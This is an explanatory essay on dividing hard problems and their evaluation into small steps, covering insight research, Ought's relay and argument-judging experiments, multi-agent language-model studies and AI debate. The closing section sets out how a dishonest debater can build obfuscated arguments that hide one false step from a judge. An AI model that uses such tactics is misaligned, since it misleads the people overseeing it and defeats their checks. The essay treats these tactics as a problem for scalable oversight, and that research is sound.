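If explaining does hinder the solver, a supervisor can limit the harm by asking for less explanation. Checking a matchstick solution requires only the finished equation, so the solver could work in silence and state the move at the end. This doesn't help when the result is too large to check by itself, the problem that led people to propose supervising steps in the first place. The supervisor would also miss any solution that the solver wrote down and passed over.

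The failed moves may be the most useful part of the record if someone reads them together, as with the failed attempts to cover the chessboard. If every attempt at III = III + III moves a stick from one number to another, a reader of the whole list can notice that no attempt changes the plus sign and ask why. These experiments tested people, though, and AI models may differ from people in how their written reasoning relates to their answers.

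## Feelings of progress and certainty: can solvers tell when they are close or right?

Someone who supervises a person's or an AI model's work step by step has to judge it before it is finished, so they need some sign of which attempts are making progress. On ordinary problems the solver can often provide one. For example, a student halfway through solving an equation knows roughly how much is left. Psychologists have tested whether people can also do this on insight problems, and whether feeling certain of a sudden answer is a good reason to believe it.

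### Getting warmer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate their "warmth", meaning how close they felt to a solution. In the main experiment, students had four minutes for each of five algebra problems and five insight problems, including a version of the animals puzzle with 27 animals. Every 15 seconds, they marked their warmth on a three-centimeter line between "cold" and "hot".

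The comparison used 39 students who had solved at least one problem of each kind. Their warmth ratings tended to rise gradually during the last minute before a correct answer on algebra problems, but rose little on insight problems until the answer came. When a solved algebra problem was paired with a solved insight problem from the same student, warmth rose more steeply on the algebra problem in about two thirds of pairs. In a smaller experiment that used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi instead of algebra, the figure was about 63%.

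Solvers can measure progress in algebra because each step brings the equation closer to the form it should have at the end. On an insight problem, comparing the current state with the goal can mislead. In the animals puzzle, for example, a solver with odd numbers in three of the four pens can seem nearly finished without being close to the solution.

Before they started, the students also estimated their chances of solving each problem and ranked the problems by how likely they were to succeed. The last two rows of the table convert the paper's correlations into percentages, where guessing would give 50%.

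| | Algebra | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success that students expected | 73% | 59% |
| Problems that they solved | 55% | 34% |
| How often a student had ranked a problem they later solved above one they didn't | 70% | 54% |
| How often the success rate of the whole group would have ranked the two correctly | 80% | 89% |

Some insight problems were reliably harder than others, but students couldn't predict which ones they would solve. A supervisor deciding where to put more effort would learn more from other people's results on the same problem than from the solver's forecast, though this doesn't help with a problem nobody has solved.

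A gradual rise in warmth may even be a bad sign. In an experiment Metcalfe published in 1986, people rated their warmth on a ten-point scale every ten seconds. On 78% of the insight problems and anagrams they solved, their ratings rose by no more than one point before the answer. Their ratings rose more gradually before wrong answers. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, suggest that people were talking themselves into answers that were merely good enough. If so, a supervisor who gives more time to workers who report steady progress could favor wrong answers.

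The design has three weaknesses. Metcalfe and Wiebe felt free to leave out problems that people in earlier experiments had said they could grind out, which made flat warmth ratings on the rest more likely. They also proposed defining insight problems by a sudden jump in warmth, and under that definition the jump can't count as a finding about them. Algebra problems differ from riddles in other ways too, such as the number of steps they take.

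### Progress that solvers don't feel

To avoid comparing different kinds of problems, later researchers gave people many problems of one kind and asked after each solution whether it had come with an "Aha!" experience. Hedne and colleagues showed 51 students 32 short videos of magic tricks, up to three times each, and asked how the magician did each trick. In one, a ball vanishes from the magician's hand and reappears under a cup. Some viewers may suddenly realize that there are two identical balls. Others may first work out that the ball never went into the hand, then ask how it could be under the cup.

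Warmth ratings did not distinguish "Aha!" solutions from the others. On a 100-point scale, they rose by about three points before "Aha!" solutions and by less than one point before the others. Because the ratings hardly rose in either case, they aren't evidence that insight comes gradually. Only 212 of the 971 solutions had enough ratings to compare, and those had three or four each.

The expected difference did appear with word puzzles. In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (2018), Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues asked 36 people to find a word that combines with each of three others. For example, "horse" combines with "power", "shoe" and "radish". People rated their warmth from 0 to 4 every five or six seconds. Between the third-to-last rating and the last, warmth rose by 2.6 points before "Aha!" solutions and by 1.4 before others. On unsolved problems, average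 warmth never rose above 1. The ratings therefore contained information, but much of it came in the last ten seconds or so, too late to help a supervisor decide whether an attempt is worth continuing.

Solvers may also make progress they can't feel. In 1990, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words, only one of which could be linked by a fourth word. Even when people couldn't find that word, they picked the right set more often than chance. In another task, clues to a single word appeared one at a time, and people's guesses got closer in meaning to the answer before they found it.

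Francis Durso, Cornelia Rea and Tom Dayton found something similar in 1994 with a riddle. A man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The solution is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them. While working on the riddle, people repeatedly rated how closely pairs of words were related. They began to rate the pairs that mattered for the solution as more related before they solved the riddle. This fits the gradual shift of attention found with eye tracking in matchstick problems.

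Some reframings may still be sudden. Kizilirmak and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched magic tricks and rated how relevant various verbs were to how each trick was done. Their ratings shifted towards the right verbs gradually before ordinary solutions and more suddenly before "Aha!" solutions.

A supervisor would struggle to use any of these measures on an unsolved problem. The researchers knew the solutions, so they knew which words, verbs or matchsticks to watch. Without the solution, a supervisor could see that someone's attention was changing but not whether the change was progress.

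### How often sudden solutions are right

People who have an "Aha!" experience usually feel sure of the answer. But people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect those that didn't, as the psychologist Carola Salvi pointed out in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, so the history of science may make this confidence seem more justified than it is. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) therefore counted both correct and incorrect insights in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. Danek, Fraps and colleagues (2014) had already begun studying the experience with magic tricks in *It's a kind of magic*, and Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022) extended this work to matchstick arithmetic in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*.

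| Experiment | Correct with "Aha!" | Correct without "Aha!" |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word puzzles, Salvi and colleagues | 94% | 78% |
| Anagrams, Salvi and colleagues | 98% | 92% |
| Rebus puzzles, Salvi and colleagues | 79% | 63% |
| Magic tricks, Danek and colleagues | 77% | 56% |
| Magic tricks, Hedne and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Matchsticks without a hint, Strickland and colleagues | 76% | 59% |
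| Matchsticks with a hint, Strickland and colleagues | 91% | 70% |

Danek and colleagues told people that an "Aha!" involves feeling relatively confident, which may have encouraged them to report one whenever they were sure. Hedne and colleagues left confidence out of their definition and found about the same gap.

Strickland and colleagues concluded that there was no link between "Aha!" and accuracy when people got no hint, because the difference in accuracy between solutions with and without an "Aha!" was not statistically significant. But the difference was 17 percentage points, about as large as in most of the other experiments. With 46 people and 188 attempted solutions, the experiment was too small to show that the link had disappeared.

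The link between having an "Aha!" and being right disappeared when people had a hint that gave away the method a problem required. The hint was that moving a stick can turn a V into an X or an X into a V. On problems that required this move, people were right 94% of the time with an "Aha!" and 96% without one, so there was hardly any room for a difference. On the other problems, the same people were right 88% of the time with an "Aha!" and 52% without.

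Salvi and colleagues think sudden solutions are more accurate because they reach awareness only when unconscious work on the problem is complete. Someone who works deliberately can stop halfway and guess. In line with this, when people worked deliberately, a larger share of their failures were wrong answers rather than timeouts.

Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, offer a less flattering explanation. In most of these puzzles, people can see at a glance that the right word fits, which makes them feel certain, while a wrong word usually doesn't fit. People who run out of time may also guess, and nobody has an "Aha!" about a guess. The feeling would then accompany correct answers without being evidence that a better process had produced them.

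Guessing probably accounts for part of the gap. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) confirmed the link between insight and accuracy in *The Aha! Glow*, using three-word puzzles in a preregistered experiment with 100 people. The odds that an answer was right nearly doubled with each additional point of insight on a 0-to-10 scale. But the instructions told people to write down their best guess if they didn't know, which would strengthen the link. Hedne and colleagues excluded attempts that ended in "don't know" or ran out of time and still found a 20-point gap in accuracy, though some of the remaining answers may also have been guesses.

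If the feeling comes from reframing, it should be strongest in people who start with the wrong approach and then find the right one. Wiley and Miller (2026) tested this in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* with 377 students and four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, had three minutes to find the solution, and then rated their "Aha!" from 1 to 5. On all four puzzles, ratings were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. On the coin triangle puzzle, for example, they averaged 3.6 and 2.3.

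But the highest "Aha!" ratings came from students whose first move was already right. On the two matchstick puzzles, students who changed their approach and succeeded felt no more of an "Aha!" than students who failed. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have reframed the problem before writing down a move, but their results still suggest that the feeling has more to do with success, and perhaps with how easily the answer came, than with a change in how students represented the problem.

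Ormerod and Ross think that interest in the feeling of insight has displaced the study of how people find solutions. Brain imaging requires many short trials, but classic insight problems take five or ten minutes and most people fail them. Researchers therefore switched to quick word puzzles and used the feeling to decide which solutions counted as insights. This is circular if they then treat the feeling as evidence of a special process. In one comparison that Ormerod and Ross cite, people reported stronger feelings of insight on anagrams than on classic insight problems.

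Ormerod helped develop the progress-monitoring account of the nine-dot problem, so he has his own theory to defend. But his criticism matters to anyone who wants to divide the work, because they can't infer from a solution feeling sudden what the solver did to find it, or which parts of that someone else could do.

### Producing false insights

Researchers can also create the feeling and attach it to something false. In a preregistered experiment reported in *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020), 300 people judged whether statements were true. Some statements had one word scrambled, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People rated a statement as more likely to be true when they had unscrambled a word in it than when they saw it in plain text, even if it was false. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram gave them an "Aha!", although finding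 the right word is no evidence that the statement is true.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports the same effect for beliefs such as "people's core qualities are fixed", in an experiment with 3,000 people that included a direct replication. A second experiment, with 1,564 people, showed that the effect occurred only when the statement and the "Aha!" came at the same moment.

In these experiments, people solved the anagram correctly and transferred their certainty to something else. In 2022, Hilary Grimmer and colleagues got people to feel an "Aha!" about a wrong solution. People first read lists of related words, then solved anagrams. Some anagrams looked like another word on the same theme but spelled something different. To take an invented example, someone who has been reading about hospitals might see "nurst" and think of "nurse", although the letters spell "turns".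 These false insights were fairly common, though they felt weaker than correct ones.

They arose because the earlier words brought the wrong answer to mind and that answer looked enough like the letters to pass a quick check. Similarly, when people divide a problem, the wording of a sub-question may suggest a wrong answer that seems to fit.

The feeling is also less reliable when there is no single right answer. The people who solved word puzzles for McGuinness and colleagues also thought of new uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two judges rated how creative the ideas were. The average within-person correlation between the strength of the insight and the quality of the result was 0.59 for the word puzzles but only 0.16 for the ideas. For each additional point of insight, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale, but the judges rated them only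 0.08 points higher.

McGuinness and colleagues also reanalyzed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The writers initially rated the creativity of their "Aha!" ideas at an average of 5.1 out of 7, but six months later they rated them at 4.6. Their ratings of their other ideas rose from 4.0 to 4.3, and the physicists' ratings rose for both kinds of idea. Part of the writers' decline may be statistical, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same thing again. The ideas were also judged only by the people who had them. But large projects such as designing a transit system are more like the writers' work than like a word puzzle, because nobody can see at a glance whether a design is right.

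### The solver's certainty as a check

Christiano's proposal for replacing insight with search depends on an evaluator, and the magic-trick results let us estimate how well the "Aha!" feeling would fill that role. Solvers reported an "Aha!" for 160 of the 414 correct solutions and 121 of the 557 wrong ones. Accepting only "Aha!" solutions would therefore reject 61% of the correct solutions and let through 22% of the wrong ones. The share of correct solutions among those accepted would be 57%, up from 43% without the filter. If only one proposal in a million were correct, the same error rates would raise the share to less than two in a million.

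Asking solvers how sure they are may not add much. For solutions without an "Aha!", each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Hedne and colleagues found no clear sign of this for "Aha!" solutions, but the difference between the two kinds of solution was too small to be conclusive.

People were also less likely to give up a wrong answer if it had come with an "Aha!". After each trick, they saw one correct explanation and three wrong ones. Those whose own solution was wrong said they had chosen the explanation most like it 63% of the time if they had felt an "Aha!", and 51% of the time if they hadn't. People who feel an "Aha!" about a wrong answer are therefore badly placed to check it themselves. A supervisor could reasonably use the feeling to decide which proposals to check first, as long as the check itself doesn't depend on it.

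## Relay programming: ten minutes per person

In autumn 2018, Ought tested what happens when everyone working on a problem has to hand it to someone else after ten minutes, whether or not they are stuck. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, came up with the idea for the game, called Relay.

The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and programming. They wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this work took over the document and the code. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

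One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A program that lists the sums one at a time has to go through about 190 million of them. It is far quicker to fill in a table with the number of ways to write each total up to 100 using no number larger than k, for each k from 1 to 99, because each entry is the sum of two earlier ones. A player who sees this can write the program in a few minutes, but one who doesn't may spend the whole turn trying to speed up the listing program.

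The 103 programmers who volunteered spent 48 hours on 40 problems. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the programmers solved four.

This result is weaker evidence against relay programming than it seems, because many chains may have stopped too early. At the time, Ought had counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem. That is about 70 minutes per problem, which one person working alone might also have needed.

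The longest chain had 41 players and still failed. The players had to count the numbers below 10^40 that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighboring digits always differ by one. The program recorded which digits it had already used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work. Nobody could easily read the whole program and find the error in ten minutes.

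A small test could have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets the conditions, and a program that forgets the leading 9 would presumably miss it. But someone has to decide to use a turn on such a test instead of on the next piece of code.

### What made a handover work

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it sometimes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. In one problem about prime numbers, the task in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

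The critics of amplification had predicted this difficulty when they argued that creative work has "wide" state. Players learned to cope by crossing out abandoned ideas, labeling their notes, and spending whole turns tidying up. Ought found it helpful when players planned the next person's turn, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept a list of tasks that marked which ones were ready to start.

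All of this helps once somebody knows what the parts are. The prime test became a ten-minute job only after an earlier player had seen that the solution needed one. Well-written notes may even make things worse if they describe the problem in an unhelpful way, because the next player has little time to question them.

The organizers drew few conclusions. They had no controlled comparison with people working alone, and most players had too little practice to learn how to divide a problem. Some players wouldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Ought called the experiments exploratory and used them mainly to find out how to run better ones.

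Ought was also testing a method closer to amplification, in which people split a question into a tree of parts and each person saw only one. Groups of seven to ten worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A question that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, but these experiments probably hadn't reached the hardest part of dividing thought. It later turned to whether people can evaluate arguments in pieces.

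### When stages help a group

Decades earlier, psychologists had worked out how much a group can gain from dividing a problem. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) reanalyzed a 1932 experiment in which Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. They asked whether the groups did better because people helped each other, or only because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

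Suppose each person has a chance p of solving a problem, and a group has r members. If one member has to solve the whole thing, the group's chance is

1 − (1 − p)^r.

If the problem has stages and any member can supply any stage, the group needs at least one success at each. With p₁, p₂ and so on for one person's chance at each stage, the group's chance is

[1 − (1 − p₁)^r] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^r] × …

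The table applies these formulas to a group of five and a problem that one person solves 10% of the time.

| Where the difficulty lies | One person's chance at each stage | Group's chance |
|---|---|---|
| The problem has no stages | 10% | 41% |
| Two equally hard stages | 32% | 72% |
| Five equally hard stages | 63% | 97% |
| One of two stages holds all the difficulty | 10% and 100% | 41% |

Stages help because the group can succeed even if none of its members could have solved the whole problem. But if all the difficulty lies in one reframing, dividing the rest of the work doesn't help. The gap between these two cases widens as problems get harder. If one person has a one in a thousand chance of solving the whole problem, five people have a 73% chance when the difficulty is spread equally over ten stages, and a 0.5% chance when it is all in one stage.

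In one of Shaw's puzzles, three married couples have to cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. Lorge and Solomon thought the puzzle has two stages. The solver first has to recognize that the boat should carry just one couple, although it has room for a third person. They compared the remaining crossings to "repetitious knitting".

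Shaw's data suggest that the rest wasn't quite so easy. Of the 21 students working alone, 8 (about 38%) got the first move right, and 3 of those 8 (also about 38%) solved the puzzle. For a group of four, the formulas give a 46% chance of success if one member has to solve everything and 72% if different members can solve different stages. Three of the five groups (60%) succeeded, but five groups are too few to choose between the two figures.

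The two-stage formula treats the stages as unrelated, although someone who is good at one may also be good at the other. Lorge and Solomon therefore tried a version with four kinds of people: those who can do both stages, only the first, only the second, or neither. This version came within about two percentage points of the groups' results on all three of Shaw's puzzles. But they had chosen the share of each kind of person to fit the data, so the match shows only that such a model could explain them.

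### Knowing when a stage is finished

These formulas assume that a group can tell when a stage is finished. In the river puzzle, someone has to propose setting off with an empty seat, which looks wasteful, and the others have to accept it. If a group of five recognizes a correct first stage only half the time, its chance of solving a problem split into two equally hard stages drops from 72% to 36%. The group would then do better if everyone attempted the whole problem and checked only the final answers, as Project Euler does.

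The 41 programmers made the opposite mistake and kept building on a stage that wasn't finished. AI agents do this too. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, published in October 2026, describes a team of agents working on mathematical problems. When agents reviewed their own submissions, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh agent then checked 206 of the submissions that had passed and rejected 20. Those 206 were selected, so the true error rate may differ. But if one finished stage in ten were wrong, a solution with ten stages would be entirely right only about a third of the time.

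Agents also have trouble accepting a good contribution from a teammate. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models scored 6% to 41% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who that was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. When only one member has found a reframing, compromising on it may be no better than rejecting it.

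### A million steps with the method supplied

The relay players had to divide each problem themselves. A good division is well known for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Shaw had used the puzzle with three disks, which requires seven moves, and only 2 of the 21 students working alone solved it.

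Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and the following rule:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
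- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model returned a move and the new positions, which went to the next call. No call needed any other information about the history or the plan.

Even a small error rate would ruin such a long chain. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, it will almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. The researchers therefore asked for several independent answers to each step, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

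p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting every move right. A lead of three, which the researchers used, gives a 99.9% chance. They also threw out very long or badly formatted answers, because these are often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The system made every move correctly. The hardest step took 18 votes, because some answers treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one.

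The experiment shows that very short steps can add up to a very long task without a single mistake. It doesn't show that the steps can be found this way, because Meyerson and colleagues wrote the rule into every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They distinguished "insights", in which a model comes up with a plan, from "execution", and said that they had tested only execution. They added that models usually suggest the same rule when asked for one, which is unsurprising for such a famous puzzle.

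Voting could do harm at a step that needs reframing, because it makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose 10% of answers use the right representation and the other 90% agree on a wrong conclusion. Accepting the first answer to get three votes ahead then cuts the chance of getting the right answer from 10% to about 0.14%. In the animals puzzle, a vote among the students who tried arithmetic would have confirmed that four odd numbers can't add up to 17. A group looking for a rare idea has to collect different answers and test them instead of counting votes.

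### Hard steps and handover notes

Voting can fail even when every voter has the right method. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places along a row. They gave each move to a separate model call and supplied the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini with voting completed 76% of its runs with 11 pieces on each side but only 16% with 12, although that puzzle takes just 168 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes only confirmed those errors.

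Whenever the model's answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out the next eight moves as well, so that the effects of a bad move might show. This raised the success rate to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. But if every answer contains the same mistake, the method accepts it without looking ahead. People who misunderstand a problem in the same way may also agree on a wrong answer.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) ran an experiment closer to the programmers' relay. A small open-weight model had to keep a running balance through a long list of transactions. In one version, a single agent processed the whole list. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note of about 225 words for the next agent. Both versions used the same 100 lists of each length.

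| Transactions | Right final balance, one agent | Right final balance, chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain did better because the single agent's error rate rose as its record of earlier transactions grew, from about 3% per transaction at the start to about 71% on the longest records. A fresh agent avoids this but may miss something the note left out. When records stay short, the missing information can cause more errors than the fresh start prevents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams at equal budgets on questions that require combining several facts.

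So short turns aren't always a handicap for AI models. But Anchan and Sen knew what the next agent would need. They told each agent to write down the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions, and no later transaction could refer to anything else. Nobody can write such a list for a Project Euler problem before understanding how to solve it.

### Teams that have to find the division

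Few experiments let the team decide entirely how to divide the work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) let up to five agents choose their own work on programming projects, but from a list of 20 subtasks the researchers had written. In a related experiment with assigned subtasks, adding agents sped up the work when most subtasks were independent but hardly helped when most depended on one another.

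Meyerson and colleagues went a little further in a small test on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied all the pairs of five-digit numbers it was given and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. The agents found out how to split the problems themselves, but multiplication is a task that children already learn to do in parts at school.

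Agents that are free to divide a task rarely do so. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Plus split only 2 of 89 tasks on a benchmark of computer work. When the researchers reran the tasks that agents had chosen to split and prevented them from splitting, they succeeded less often. This suggests that agents can divide tasks usefully, at least the tasks they choose to divide, which may be the ones whose parts are easiest to see.

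In November 2026, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* reported on teams of ten agents with no manager and no assigned parts. The agents worked in parallel and posted on a shared forum, mostly about what they had tried and how it had scored. On one machine-learning task, the teams scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1. Both groups had the same number of agents and the same amount of time, so the gain came from what the agents shared.

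The researchers also tried teams in which one agent assigned the work and the others didn't communicate with each other, which is closer to factored cognition. These teams did worse. On a different task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. This fits the engineer's argument that design teams need to keep explaining things to each other. The result is stronger evidence against this way of dividing work than against dividing work in general, because a manager with a better plan might have done better.

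When agents shared posts, they agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and large teams tended to settle on one solution. Ten agents who read each other's posts may therefore find fewer ways to reframe a problem than ten who don't.

One response is to assign some agents to question the approach. *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, also from November 2026, describes a system for finding proofs in which one agent develops the argument while two "scouts" work in separate sessions and help judge whether the route is still worth pursuing. Its designers had noticed that agent systems tend to force a proof along the route they have chosen. When a step is hard to prove, an agent may add a condition and then extend the argument to justify it. Unlike the relay players and the Hanoi agents, the scouts aren't given a piece of the solution to work on, and their task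 requires them to know what the whole team is trying to prove.

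## Judging an argument one step at a time

Under Christiano's proposal to replace insight with search, people still have to divide the evaluation into steps. Ought tested this part separately after the relay experiments. In a January 2020 study, people judged arguments about film reviews while seeing only one step of each argument.

### Claims about film reviews

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, with sub-claims that supported the claim and short quotations that supported each sub-claim. They did this for false claims too. A second expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the review.

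The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw a single sub-claim with the quotations for and against it. Ought combined the answers by a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree looked valid.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Some of the 2,722 judgments were on simpler versions, in which people saw either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotations but no sub-claims. People who saw the claim alone did no better than chance, so the judges weren't relying on what they already knew about the films.

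At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. The researchers therefore needed a rule for combining the judges' estimates, and they chose it after seeing the data.

| A step passes if | Share of accepted claims that were true (precision) | Share of true claims accepted (recall) | Share of all claims sorted correctly (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest estimate is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
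| The 25th percentile of the estimates is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle estimate is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The rule in the first row almost gives the most doubtful judge a veto. This probably helped because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, ten of which were true. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. The other two rules were barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The study also doesn't show that sub-claims helped. When judges saw the main claim with only quotations, the best rule reached a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65, too close to the results with sub-claims to show a difference.

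A weakest-link rule also becomes harder to pass as arguments get longer. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, and 42% of the true claims passed, as one would expect if each step of a true claim had an independent chance of about 81% of passing. At that rate, a true claim with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that larger trees would help because each step could be simpler, but the steps would have to be much easier to judge just to make up for their number.

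### Evidence that isn't there

Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had let through under the rule in the second row. In eight, the judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence.

One of these claims concerned a film that China had banned. In simplified form, it was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world. The sub-claims were that the reviewer:

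- emphasized the film's political statements about Chinese history
- emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism
- described its politically charged reception
- was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

No sub-claim links the politics to the excitement, but a reader who sees three points about politics and then one about excitement can easily assume that the first caused the second. In fact, the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert had read the review but could not object, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in a review lists what the review leaves out.

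A more careful judge could have caught this mistake without reading the review, since the four sub-claims don't add up to the claim. Another false claim, that a film's characters were high-school activists, was harder to catch. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, were scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal had room for only 200. A judge who believed this claim was drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence, so more care would not have helped.

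The same limit led judges to reject true claims. They rejected 12 under the same rule, and in six of these the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. In one review, a paragraph describes the rude strangers a decent woman puts up with before she snaps. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it does.

Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims as well as quote. This would deal with the case of the banned film, but Ought did not test it. Ought's own employees wrote the claims used in the study, knew its purpose, and picked claims that suited small trees, so the results may not apply to arguments in general.

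### Debate and the hidden flaw

Debate gives the judge an opponent who is free to object. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a piece of software:

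1. The critic objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right.
3. The critic picks out one line, which calls a library, and says that the library doesn't work that way.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

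A person can look up the version without reading the rest of the code. This is still a local check, but the debaters chose which step the person checks. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge can settle questions this way even when the full argument is far too long to read.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people tried to judge debates about physics problems one step at a time. To make sure the judges would find the problems hard, the researchers chose people who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

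Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, much as in the banned film example. The new rules let the opponent challenge the inference as well as the individual claims.

They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has many steps, each plausible, and a flaw somewhere that neither debater can find. Suppose one debater claims that a certain 617-digit number has no prime factors other than itself. The opponent can run a quick test to show that the claim is false, but finding the factors would take an enormous amount of computing. The dishonest debater then splits the claim into two, that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that one half is wrong but not which one, and the same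 thing happens when the debater splits either half again.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they also sketch a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

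Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one must be false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits each of these claims in a similar way, choosing statements so that a true claim never produces a false one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could build arguments like this for every physics question they had studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every step.

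If an argument has 100 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The argument is probably wrong, even though no single step looks wrong and a judge who checks one at random will find it sound 99 times out of 100. For the whole argument to be 95% reliable, each step can have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing. Ought's judges were nowhere near that precise, and often disagreed about whether a step was likely at all.

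An honest argument can look the same, with a hundred steps that all have to hold and an opponent who can say there is probably a mistake somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide for the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

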